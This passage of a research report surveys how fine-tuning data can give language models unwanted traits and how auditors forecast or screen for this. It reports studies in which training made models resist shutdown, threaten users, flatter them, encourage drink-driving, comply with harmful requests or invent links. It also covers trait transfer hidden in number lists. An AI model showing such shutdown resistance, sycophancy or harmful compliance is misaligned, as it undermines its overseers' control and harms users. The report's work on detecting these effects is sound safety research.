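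A logistic regression, fitted to 2,336 past outcomes, turns the inputs into a probability:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −1.97 + 0.96*α* − 0.50*γ* + 2.40*B* − 0.19*b*

Each input is measured in standard deviations above or below its average. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. If the coherence and spillover scores are both one standard deviation above average, the right-hand side is −0.07 and the forecast rises to 48%. If both are one standard deviation below, the forecast is 2%.

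Broad spillover has the largest weight because a dataset that causes one failure usually causes several. The correlation between broad spillover and the number of failures that emerged was 0.79. For example, invented medical statistics could make a model more inclined to seek power, although they aren't about power. The dataset's high score for hallucination would then be a better warning than its low score for power-seeking. Chen and colleagues explain this pattern by saying that the model adopts a broadly bad character. Li and colleagues dispute this explanation, but the correlation is useful for forecasting either way.

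The forecast nevertheless depends less on this input than its weight suggests. Broad spillover is the maximum of the coherence scores, so the two inputs have a correlation of 0.97 and either can stand in for the other. The negative weight on coherence comes from this overlap and doesn't mean that deliberately pushing towards a failure makes that failure less likely. Chen and colleagues refitted the formula with different inputs to see which mattered.

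| Inputs | AUROC on all test questions | AUROC within one failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 |
| Without coherence | 0.802 | 0.800 |
| Without broad spillover | 0.809 | not reported |
| Without either, so no reading of the data | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| Without the base rate | 0.655 | not reported |
| Base rate only | 0.713 | 0.500 |

Dropping broad spillover doesn't make the forecasts worse. Dropping the base rate hurts them most, but an auditor can't use the base rate to choose between datasets, because it gives every dataset the same score for a given failure. The last column measures how well the forecaster ranks datasets by their risk of causing one particular failure, such as deception. On this test, the base rate alone does no better than guessing, and reading the data raises the AUROC from 0.700 to about 0.8.

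GPT-5's instructions limit what this kind of reading can find. GPT-5 is instructed to look for problematic behaviour in the assistant's answers, and to call a dataset benign if the answers are helpful, correct and suitably cautious. It would probably call sound advice on haggling benign even if training on that advice made a model less truthful. It could also give too little weight to a property such as answer length, which Rao and colleagues found could account for most of an apparent change in alignment. GPT-5 can look up length statistics, but they affect the forecast only if they influence the coherence score.

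### Leading models as forecasters

To make the test hard, Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to results from twelve weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, with datasets not used in the fitting. Of the 426 test questions, 95 (22%) concerned failures that had emerged.

The final version of the forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801, and it was right 69.7% of the time on a version of the test with equal numbers of real and false cases. The researchers also prompted 17 leading language models with 100 rows of the data, a definition of the failure, sample questions and a description of the target model. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. On the balanced test, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Models that forecast the effects of training on themselves did worse than chance, at 0.448, though these were the benchmark's target models and weaker than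 the other forecasters.

More data in the prompt did not help. Two of the leading models forecast best with 100 rows and slightly worse with 200 or 350. The models seem to have lacked knowledge of how training usually turns out. The base rate alone beat all of them, with an AUROC of 0.713, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when the researchers gave it the four inputs. Results from weaker models already trained on the same dataset also helped, raising AUROCs to between 0.72 and 0.76, but getting those results requires training runs.

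Even with the four inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol estimated probabilities poorly. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the fitted formula (lower is better). Always forecasting 25%, roughly the rate in the earlier training runs, would have scored about 0.17. A language model can read the data, but a formula fitted to past results makes much better forecasts from what the model finds.

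The forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is in general, not how it will affect a particular model. Only the starting rate depends on the target model, and it contributes little to the forecast. This is a limitation, because up to 40% of the variation in past outcomes came from particular pairings of model and dataset, although part of that is noise. But the method doesn't need the target model's activations, so it works for proprietary models such as GPT-4.1.

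Another doubt is that the benchmark tests whether a model picks a bad answer from a list, which is not the same as volunteering one in conversation. Chen and colleagues also used the scores to filter training data, but the benefits for open-ended behaviour were unclear. All the datasets contain about 1,000 examples. When the researchers divided the models and datasets at random instead, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82, so the result depends a good deal on which models and datasets are in the test.

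### Transluce's collection of ordinary-looking datasets

An auditor can look for flawed answers, but Ye and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, set out to collect datasets with much fainter clues. Their collection, released in November 2026, has 6,575 datasets, most with about 150 prompts and responses. Earlier research had produced fewer than a hundred datasets with surprising side effects. Each dataset in the new collection makes a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, more likely to show one of eight target behaviours, which include resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed under criticism, answering as if in the nineteenth century and recommending academic careers.

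They looked for datasets with three properties:

- Elicitation: after training, the model shows the behaviour more often than before, on prompts that mostly don't mention it.
- Naturalness: the data reads like ordinary training data. A language model compares pairs of datasets, and its choices give each one a rating, as in chess.
- Surprise: auditors who read the data fail to predict the behaviour. Three language models each choose from the list of eight, and a fourth model separately names up to four effects without seeing the list.

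An automated search generated or selected candidate datasets, trained the small model on them and favoured those that scored well. Such a search can exploit quirks of its judges, so Ye and colleagues rescored the 9,119 candidates with stronger models not used in the search. They kept the 72% that still raised the target behaviour, whatever their scores for naturalness and surprise, so the collection includes both easy and hard cases. All three multiple-choice auditors missed the target in 20% of the datasets, compared with about 67% expected if each had guessed independently.

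One dataset that all three missed consists of friendly help with dinners and homework. In one row, a tired cook asks whether to brown the sausages first, and the assistant cheerfully says there is no need. After training on this data, the small model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could definitely drive home. It scored 0.224 for encouraging drink-driving, up from 0.102 before training. The model may have learned to reassure people about cooking and then done the same about driving. Ye and colleagues had already rewritten their test prompts once, because the first version gave high scores to any model that reassured users about everything.

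To test whether the effects were specific to Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers trained five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. The target behaviour increased in all five models for 72% of the datasets. The figure was 85% for the nineteenth-century character and 55% for drink-driving. Effects that the auditors missed were more likely to depend on quirks of one model. Of the datasets that all three auditors had missed, 53% affected all five models, compared with 84% of those the auditors had predicted correctly.

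Ye and colleagues infer that side effects are largely properties of the data. Their experiment supports this only in part, because it has no matched control. They counted a behaviour as a side effect if it was more frequent than in the model before fine-tuning, but later found that fine-tuning on ordinary conversations also raised the rates of some behaviours. An effect of fine-tuning in general would also appear in all five models. In an extended release with 18 behaviours, the researchers also required a dataset's score to exceed the average for 40 models trained on random ordinary data by at least three standard deviations. They have not reported how many datasets affect all five models under this stricter rule.

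### Human experts and a model

Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning researchers, most of them doctoral students or graduates, to predict the effects of 64 datasets from the collection. Each participant read nine datasets and predicted one of the eight behaviours for each. One of the nine was an attention check that openly showed its behaviour, and the team excluded the four people who got it wrong. The other 21 made 168 predictions on the real datasets, taking a median of 2.6 minutes each.

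After the study, the team found that each of the 64 datasets caused at least one behaviour besides its target. They therefore counted any behaviour that a dataset caused as a correct answer, so a random guess would be right about half the time.

| Scoring rule | Random guess | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Target behaviour only | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

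The researchers did only slightly better than chance under either rule. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, so they had some sense of when they were guessing. They did worst on the most natural-looking datasets, scoring 7 points above chance, compared with 22 on the least natural. A professional auditor would take longer than 2.6 minutes and could run searches or consult colleagues, so the result applies only to quick expert reading.

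GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score came partly from repeating one answer, "resisting shutdown". It made 192 predictions, three for each dataset, and named the target in 110. It answered "resisting shutdown" in 64 of the other 82, and 44 of those answers were correct because 43 of the 64 datasets cause this behaviour. These 44 answers make up about a quarter of its correct predictions, and without them its score would have been 64%. Someone who gave the same answer for every dataset without reading any of them would have scored 67%, which is higher than the human experts' score.

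Ye and colleagues think resisting shutdown is so common because the untrained model tends to answer questions about its own shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to engage with them. If so, the most frequent correct answer in the study had little to do with what any dataset was about. The score for the target behaviour alone, 57% against 12.5% expected by chance, is better evidence that the model could read the data. Larger models were not always better, since the most expensive of three related models was not always the most accurate across the wider collection.

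### Several effects at once, and some that vanish

Datasets in the rest of the collection also usually have several side effects. Ye and colleagues took 540 datasets from the extended release, trained the small model on each again and tested it for all 18 behaviours. Of the datasets that again caused their target behaviour, 96% also caused at least one other, and they caused four others on average. Three behaviours, including resisting shutdown and endorsing users' delusions, appeared with more than half of the datasets, whatever their target.

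Scoring auditors only on the target effect makes the datasets look more surprising than they are, because an auditor who names a real effect other than the target is marked wrong. All three auditors missed the target in 44% of the 540 sampled datasets. Counting any real effect as correct lowers this to 28%.

In the second training run, only 66% of the 540 datasets passed the strict rule for their target behaviour again, and 75% passed the original, easier test. The datasets that failed tended to have lower scores for the target behaviour in the first run, with a median of 0.089, compared with 0.103 for those that passed again. A quarter of the effects failed the easier test on the model used in the search, which is odd because 72% of the full collection affected five other models at once. The two figures come from different samples and judges, but the contrast adds to the suspicion that some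 of the transfer was a generic effect of fine-tuning.

The effects are also small. One dataset, published as an example of data that leads to threats against the user, produced any sign of threats in only 3 of 96 responses. All the datasets are synthetic, the tests consist of single questions and answers, and 150 examples are very few compared with the millions a company might use. A signal that takes up a whole dataset here might have no effect as a tiny part of a real training mixture, or it might build up over many more examples.

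### Why the two studies disagree about language models

GPT-5.6 Sol was right 49% of the time in one study and 86% in the other. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time in both.

| | Alignment forecasting | Transluce's study |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will this failure emerge in this model? | Which of eight behaviours does this dataset cause? |
| Can the right answer be "none"? | Yes | No |
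| Share of possible answers that are right | 22% | About 50% |
| What a rise has to exceed | Drift after harmless fine-tuning | The untrained model's rate |

The difference in task probably matters most. Transluce told the model that every dataset had a side effect, so it only had to choose the most likely behaviour, without knowing whether any effect would be large enough to matter. In the forecasting benchmark, most of the proposed failures had not emerged, and the model had to judge whether a rise would pass a threshold that depended on six training runs it had never seen. Ye and colleagues tried offering "none of the above" in an early experiment, but removed it because the auditors chose it too often.

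Chen and colleagues' own results support this explanation. For a fixed dataset, the base rate alone ranks the 16 failures with an AUROC of 0.824, because some failures are more common than others. Using the base rate this way is like answering "resisting shutdown" every time, and reading the data adds almost nothing to it. Reading the data does help with the much harder task of ranking datasets for a fixed failure, where the base rate is useless.

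An auditor deciding which of many datasets to approve faces the harder task, so the 86% figure is a poor guide to how well a language model would do that job. Because every dataset in Transluce's study had a side effect, the study can't show how often an auditor would flag harmless data. The forecasting result is closer to what an audit needs, but it may understate what language models can do, since the researchers prompted them without any record of past training runs. A company that keeps such records could include them in the prompt.

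### What an alarm is worth

Even the best forecaster in these studies would raise many false alarms. Suppose a screen is right 70% of the time on real cases and 70% of the time on false ones, which is close to the forecaster's accuracy on the balanced test. If a share *r* of all cases is real, the share of its alarms that are true is

0.7*r* / (0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*))

The table applies this to 1,000 cases, first at the benchmark's rate of 22% and then at an invented rate of 2%.

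| | 22% of cases are real | 2% of cases are real |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 220 | 20 |
| Real cases flagged | 154 | 14 |
| False cases flagged | 234 | 294 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 40% | 4.5% |

Nobody knows what share of cases would be real in ordinary training data, but it is probably well below the benchmark's 22%, because Chen and colleagues wrote many of their datasets to cause failures. The forecaster's probabilities would then need to be lowered too. If everything else stayed the same, a 40% forecast on the benchmark would correspond to about 5% in data where only 2% of cases are real.

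Suppose a developer divides a large corpus into 10,000 blocks and screens each one for deception. If 2% of the blocks would make the model more deceptive, the screen flags 3,080 blocks, of which 140 are harmful, and misses another 60 harmful ones. Deleting every flagged block would remove almost a third of the corpus, nearly all of it harmless. Screening for all 16 failure modes would produce an average of 4.8 false alarms per harmless block. Half of the deception alarms would be correct if the screen's false-alarm rate fell from 30% to about 1.4% and it still caught the same share of harmful blocks.

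The screen could still help a developer decide which blocks to test by training. Trial runs on the flagged blocks, each with a matched control, would take about 31% of the work of testing every block and find 70% of the harmful ones. A developer who can't run 3,080 trials could start with the highest-scoring blocks. But trials on separate blocks can't reveal a pattern that arises only when the blocks are combined, such as the one that led Tülu 3 to answer formal prose with a computer program.

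## Screening data with a model's activations and gradients

The text-reading forecaster built by Chen and colleagues gives nearly the same warning whichever model a developer plans to train. Reading the number lists also failed to reveal the love of owls in them. A developer who has a model's weights can run the data through the model and compute its activations and gradients. Activations show how the model represents a text, and gradients show how its weights would have to change to make that text more probable.

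### Scoring data for a named trait

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and later studies follow much the same procedure. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted a vector for "evil" in five steps:

1. They wrote two opposing prompts, one that brings out a character who harms and manipulates people and one that brings out a harmless character.
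2. They collected the model's responses under each prompt to the same 20 questions, using five different wordings of the prompt.
3. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the intended character and for coherence, and they discarded any response that fell short on either.
4. At one layer of the model, they averaged the activations over the remaining responses in each group.
5. They subtracted one average from the other.

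*v* = average activation (evil) − average activation (harmless)

In an invented example with two numbers per activation, the evil responses average (4, 3) and the harmless ones average (1, −1). Subtracting the harmless average from the evil one gives (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1. A new response with activations (2.5, 2) then has an evil score of 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.1.

A high score doesn't mean that training on a response would change the model. A villain's speech in a story scores high, but if the model already writes such speeches on request, it has little to learn from another. Projection difference therefore subtracts the score of the model's own response to the same prompt:

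score = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response in the dataset, *y*′ is the response the model writes before training, and *a* is the average activation over a response. The dataset's score is the average score over all the pairs.

| Prompt (all figures invented) | Dataset's response | Model's own response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a supplier for a refund | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
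| Turn down a job offer | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Write a villain's speech | 6.0 | 6.2 | −0.2 |

The dataset scores 0.67, almost entirely because of the refund letter. Without the subtraction, the villain's speech would have looked like the most dangerous item.

Because both responses answer the same prompt, the subtraction cancels much of the topic's contribution, which is a drawback when auditing subject matter. A dataset of negotiation advice that closely matched what the model would have written anyway would score near zero, and the audit would miss any effect of training on negotiation as a topic.

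Screening with a trait vector also requires someone to think of the trait first. There is no reason to expect nineteenth-century bird names to score high on a vector for evil. In experiments by Blank and colleagues, student models trained on numbers generated by a steered teacher picked up the steering direction even when it was random and so matched no trait that anyone would have a vector for.

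### How well trait scores predict behaviour

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report that the original persona-vector study found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a vector and how strongly the model then shows the corresponding trait. That movement can be measured only after training, so screening also depends on whether the data's score predicts the movement.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested that link by running their datasets of wrong answers through the model before training it on them, and measuring eight persona vectors. In mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose as the answers became more wrong, and so did misalignment after training. Within each subject, ranking the datasets by these scores would have put them in roughly the right order of risk.

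For the false accounts of recent news events, the vectors didn't separate the more harmful version from the less harmful one. Both versions scored higher than a true account on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, by similar amounts. The vectors probably worked on the wrong answers only because the more harmful answers also happened to contain more falsehood.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested persona vectors on OpenAssistant, a public collection of more than 10,000 human-written conversation trees, of which about 2–3% is toxic. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on the English part raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its score for evil from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The researchers then ranked the examples by their projection on the evil vector, without subtracting the model's own responses, and trained only on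 the 5% that looked safest. The resulting model still scored 67 for following instructions, but 0.8 for evil.

This result is useful for choosing data, but it is weaker evidence that the vector found the harmful examples. Harm grew with the amount of training data, so some of the improvement may come from using less of it. All the evil scores are also very low, and the whole difference is 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

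### Adding a dataset's average to the model

A method published in February 2026 needs no trait vector. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call the task of predicting side effects before training Data2Behavior. They run every training example through the untrained model, record the activations at the example's last token, and average them at each layer:

*h* = (1/*n*) Σ *h*ᵢ

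They then ask the untrained model test questions while adding a multiple of this average to its activations at every layer:

new activation = *a* + α*h*

The idea is that the average contains faint traces of what the dataset would teach, so adding it imitates training. The scaling factor α sets the strength. The researchers tried this with data from teacher models told to love pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. The panda data consisted of lists of numbers, and the other datasets consisted of ordinary-looking text. Screening had removed references to the favourites. The table shows how often the model Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

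| Favourite | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The panda and UK predictions are close. The Reagan prediction is in the right direction, but a developer would be unlikely to guess from it that the trained model would name Reagan almost every time. The method wrongly predicted a rise for New York, where training caused a collapse.

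The New York result shows why a matched control matters. Training on normal data, with no hidden favourite, lowered the rate even further, to 0.8%. Compared with that control, the biased data raised the preference by 2.6 percentage points, so the method may have detected the bias correctly. But it missed a general effect of fine-tuning that was about thirty times as large.

The choice of α makes the predictions look better than they would in an audit. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which an auditor can't do before the outcome is known. An auditor could instead use the rule in the paper's appendix, which takes the largest α at which the model still writes coherently and shows the behaviour most strongly. But choosing α for the strongest behaviour will tend to exaggerate the risk. The researchers also set a prediction to zero if it differed from the starting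 rate by less than a threshold, which varied by model and task. This set all four predictions for the control data to zero, so the clear separation between biased and normal data depends partly on the threshold.

The method gave mixed results on safety. Before training, Qwen3-14B answered 40.75% of a set of attack prompts unsafely. Training on harmless instruction data raised this to 41.85% if the data included safety topics and 44.85% if it didn't. The method predicted 47.25% and 52.1%, which were too high but in the right order. For the data with safety topics, subtracting twice the average raised the rate to 48%, slightly more than adding it did. Subtracting it should have lowered the rate if the average pointed towards unsafe behaviour, so some of the predicted rise may come from disturbing the model's activations, whatever the data contains.

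The method takes less compute than fine-tuning. The panda prediction took 449 GPU-seconds, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning, and on Gemma 3 12B the figures were 708 and 7,371. The method can also work with a few examples. With four of the 8,747 Reagan examples and α set to 1, the predicted preference rose from 9.4% to 15.6%.

Four examples were enough because every example in the dataset carried the same bias. If only 1 in 100 did, the average would contain about a hundredth of the signal. The auditor couldn't compensate by raising α a hundredfold, because the Reagan predictions already became repetitive nonsense at around α = 3. Wang, Xu and colleagues leave mixed datasets to future work.

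*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) casts doubt on whether activations reveal traits hidden in numbers. It examined number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal, in two smaller models. The untrained model's activations on the lists did not correlate with the direction for the teacher's animal. Its average gradients did correlate with it, but only when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector rather than a system prompt.

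Hadley and Gultepe think the trait passes from teacher to student through accidental connections in the weights. Their evidence is that adding random noise to the weights the two models share made the student's change in preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. If the connections are accidental, activations on the numbers need not point towards anything that means "owl". The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because Data2Behavior looks for a change in the model's answers rather than a known direction. But its only test with number lists used pandas, so there is little evidence for using it on such data.

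### Estimating the influence of one example

Influence functions, an older idea from statistics, estimate how much each training example contributes to a behaviour. Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss over a dataset. If one example *z* then counts slightly more, by an amount ε, the best weights move a little. The total gradient has to be zero at the new minimum, so the change in the weights, Δθ, approximately satisfies

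*H* Δθ + ε∇*L*(*z*) = 0, and therefore Δθ = −ε *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)

∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the example. *H*, the Hessian, records how quickly the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights move. If the number φ measures a behaviour, the effect of the example on that behaviour is

influence of *z* = −∇φᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

A toy model with a single weight *w* shows how this works. It predicts *w* for every input, its three training values are 1, 2 and 6, and its loss is half the squared error. Training sets *w* to the average, 3. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the value 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. If the behaviour of interest is *w* itself, the influence of that example is 3. Removing one of three examples means setting ε to −1/3, so the formula predicts that *w* will fall by 1, to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates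 the change because it is an approximation for tiny changes.

For a model with 7 billion weights, the full Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it, or leave it out and check how closely the two gradients align.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested influence scores by retraining. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and it then gave misaligned answers to 45% of general questions. To measure φ, they sampled answers from the misaligned model and had a judge score them. They then removed a fifth of the training data and retrained, doing 12 runs for each method of choosing what to remove.

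| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Chosen at random | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |

The safety classifier WildGuard rated every example unsafe, and removing the ones it rated worst made no significant difference. How harmful a piece of advice looks is therefore a poor guide to how much it will change the model's character. Training on only the most influential tenth of the data produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth produced about 20 points less.

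Influence may partly measure how well an example teaches the narrow task. After training on the least influential fifth, the model gave bad advice on the original subject slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on everything. The scores worked best on the model that produced them. Scores from other Qwen, Llama and OLMo models helped less, so a developer who computed influence on a small model to save money would lose some accuracy when screening data for a large one.

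### Influence on a concept

Influence functions usually define φ by a model's answer to a particular question, so the results can reflect the wrong features of the answer. In one case from Kowal and colleagues, a misaligned model advised a user who wanted revenge to buy a weapon, and its answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and food highest among the training topics.

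Their method, Concept Influence, keeps the formula but sets φ to the model's activation along a chosen direction, such as the persona vector for evil. The researchers grouped the training examples by sparse-autoencoder features and found that, for the same answer, the most influential topics became slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, and crime. An auditor could use such groups to see which subjects in a dataset contribute most to a trait. In this case, however, most of the topics' influence came from harmful examples, so the effect of topic was not separated from the effect of harmful content.

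For the main test, Kowal and colleagues mixed equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples in each of four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong mathematics. They ranked the examples by each method, removed those at the top or bottom, and retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Concept Influence shifted the evil score most effectively on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, training on the full dataset produced an evil score near 1, while training on the selected examples produced a score about ten times as high.

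Kowal and colleagues also show that projection difference roughly approximates Concept Influence. It ignores the effects of two matrices, the Hessian and one that relates the test input to the training example. This leaves the alignment between the trait vector and the change in activations that training on the example would encourage. The difference between the dataset's response and the model's own approximates that change.

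The simplified methods are much faster but somewhat less accurate. Projection did well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, as it did for medical advice and opinions. On wrong mathematics, plain projection sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, and projection difference became less reliable than influence functions. The faster methods are thus weakest when the change in behaviour has little to do with the topic of the data, which is the case a subject-matter audit is meant to find.

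### Starting from an observed behaviour

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) builds the direction from a fault that has already appeared. OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests before it was trained on preference pairs. After training, it complied if the request included a formatting instruction. For example, it complied when asked for false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words.

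Goodfire's researchers found 150 prompts of this type on which the model had changed its answer. With the activations of the model before preference training, they computed

behaviour vector = average of [*a*(answer after training) − *a*(answer before training)]

pair vector = *a*(preferred answer) − *a*(rejected answer)

They ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by the cosine similarity between the two vectors. The highest-ranked pairs contained requests for crude or sexual comic fiction in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs included many similar requests with the labels reversed. Sorting the pairs by topic would have put both groups together, although they pushed the model in opposite directions.

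| Change to the preference data before retraining | Reduction in the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on the highest-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from the worst 4 of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% |

The probe beat a language-model judge and a gradient method overall, but both did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a few pairs. Running the probe took about 12 hours on an H100 graphics chip and cost roughly $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe.

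The probe can't detect a fault before a model has it, because building it requires answers from a model with that fault. A developer might save the probe and use it to screen later datasets, but Goodfire tested it only on the data that had caused the fault. The company also tried to find faults without specifying them in advance, by grouping test prompts and training pairs whose vectors matched. This method revealed a rise in compliance with harmful requests, but it also requires the model both before and after training.

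The harmful behaviour came from a distinct set of pairs, but other behaviours may not. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that judges, probes, activation methods and gradient methods did no better than random removal for most of the behaviours it examined. For example, removing the 10% of documents that the methods selected did not change how often the model told users that their feelings were valid, even though fewer than 0.2% of documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". The same methods worked on a mixture of harmless data and data that causes emergent misalignment, where a language-model judge performed best and a probe came second.

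A topic could change a model's character through a small contribution from every example. In that case, no small set of examples would account for the change, and ranking examples would reveal little.

### Sparse autoencoders on preference data

An auditor can also compare preferred and rejected answers without choosing a trait first. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, did this for Dolci, a public preference dataset from the Olmo project. They broke the activations on each answer into features with a sparse autoencoder, the same tool that produced the toxic-persona feature in GPT-4o, and grouped features that tend to occur together.

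Next, they sorted the preference pairs into groups and measured how often each type of feature appeared in the preferred answer but not the rejected one. For a feature *f* and a group of pairs, the score is

Δ = (average of *u* inside the group) − (average of *u* outside it)

where *u* is +1 if *f* appears only in the preferred answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 pairs have answers about medicines. A refusal feature appears only in the preferred answer in 100 of them and only in the rejected answer in 300, so the average is −0.2. If the average elsewhere is +0.05, Δ is −0.25, and the labels favour refusals much less on medicines than on other subjects. The comparison with the rest of the dataset removes effects that occur everywhere. Preferred answers may be longer, for instance, and so activate more features of every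 type.

The researchers grouped Dolci's preference pairs in two ways, by the content of the answers and by the content of the prompts. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and compared the predicted changes in features with the actual ones. Predictions based on the answer groups had an *R*² of 0.9, meaning that they accounted for 90% of the variation. Predictions based on the prompt groups had an *R*² of 0.58. Many of those groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model much.

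The prompts for the comparison came from Dolci itself, so these figures show that the method can predict what a model learns within the subjects of its training data, but they don't measure side effects. The same autoencoder supplied the predictions and the measurements, so both would miss any change that its features don't represent.

The tool did find problems a developer would want to know about. Many pairs rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model resisted attacks less well on standard safety tests. Smaller groups of pairs made the trained model more likely to flatter users who had speculative ideas about physics, write questionable fan fiction, recognise which benchmark a question came from, and add links, mostly invented, to answers on sensitive subjects.

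The physics case is the closest to an effect of subject matter, and the flattery doesn't seem to have spread far. On general tests of sycophancy, the model's score was already high before preference training and changed only slightly. Bhalla and colleagues also tried to stop the model from learning the four habits, using methods such as changing the reward and filtering the data. Each habit became less common on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the other habits are entangled with behaviour the model learns from the rest of the data.

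### Access, cost and scale

All of these methods need the model's weights, so a customer who fine-tunes a proprietary model through its developer's interface can't use them.

| Method | Needs a model already trained on the data? | Reported cost | Needs a named behaviour? | Tested on mixed data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | No | 57 s per 1,000 examples | Yes | Yes, including real chats |
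| Projection difference | No | 142 s per 1,000 examples | Yes | Yes, including real chats |
| Data2Behavior | No | 449 s for the panda data | Yes, to choose test questions | No |
| Sparse-autoencoder comparison | No | One pass over the data, plus training the autoencoder | No | Yes, real preference data |
| Probe-based attribution | Yes, to build the probe | About 114 s per 1,000 pairs | Yes, except for the grouping method | Yes, real preference data |
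| Influence functions | Yes | 1,161 s per 1,000 examples, plus the Hessian | Yes | Yes, including real chats |
| Concept Influence | Yes | 1,170 s per 1,000 examples, plus the Hessian | Yes | Yes, including real chats |

The running times come from different models and hardware, so only large differences are meaningful. Projection is eight to twenty times as fast as the gradient methods. Projection difference is slower than plain projection because the model has to generate its own response to every prompt.

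When screening fine-tuning data, a developer can partly get around the need for a trained model by training a trial copy on a few thousand examples. If the copy misbehaves, influence scores computed from gradients can help find the examples responsible. These scores only help to explain misbehaviour that the developer has already found, so the developer still has to test the copy for the relevant behaviour.

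Before training, only the sparse-autoencoder comparison can suggest a problem that nobody has thought of, and it needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Bhalla and colleagues mention a variant for ordinary fine-tuning data and used it to find more of the questionable fan fiction. SALVE, which Hu and colleagues used to recover hidden traits as readable prompts, also doesn't need a named trait.

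A method that reports only a dataset's average score can miss a small group of unusual examples. Suppose 2% of a dataset has a projection difference of 5 and the rest has 0. The average is then 0.1, which an auditor would probably ignore, although the 2% would be easy to see in the individual scores. Individual scores are less helpful when the signal is faint in every example, as in subliminal learning, and averaging is needed to detect it.

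Pretraining corpora are far larger than any dataset in these tests. Running text through a model takes roughly a third of the computation needed to train on it. Each model in the alignment pretraining study took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, so plain projection over the whole corpus with a model of the same size would take roughly 6,700 GPU-hours. Computing a separate gradient for every document would take about as long as training, and any work on the Hessian would add to that. Screening a random sample would take much less computation and could estimate the corpus's average score, but it would miss rare documents. Projection difference doesn't apply directly, because ordinary web text has no prompts for the model to answer.

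An auditor also needs a model to screen the data with before the new model exists. The auditor could use an older model or a very early version of the new one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working persona vectors from OLMo 3 after only 0.22% of its pretraining, and those vectors still steered the finished assistant. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, and the vector for humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining. The study tested steering, so it is still unknown whether such early vectors could predict how text the model has yet to see would affect it.

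## What happens when flagged data is removed, diluted or kept

Deleting flagged data from a pretraining corpus works fairly well for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, but there is much less evidence that it prevents changes to a model's character. Mixing flagged data with harmless examples is risky because it can hide the data's effect on the model or even strengthen it.

### Removing a subject from pretraining

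In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic in August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a corpus and trained models from scratch on the rest. Each filtered model had a counterpart trained on the same number of unfiltered documents.

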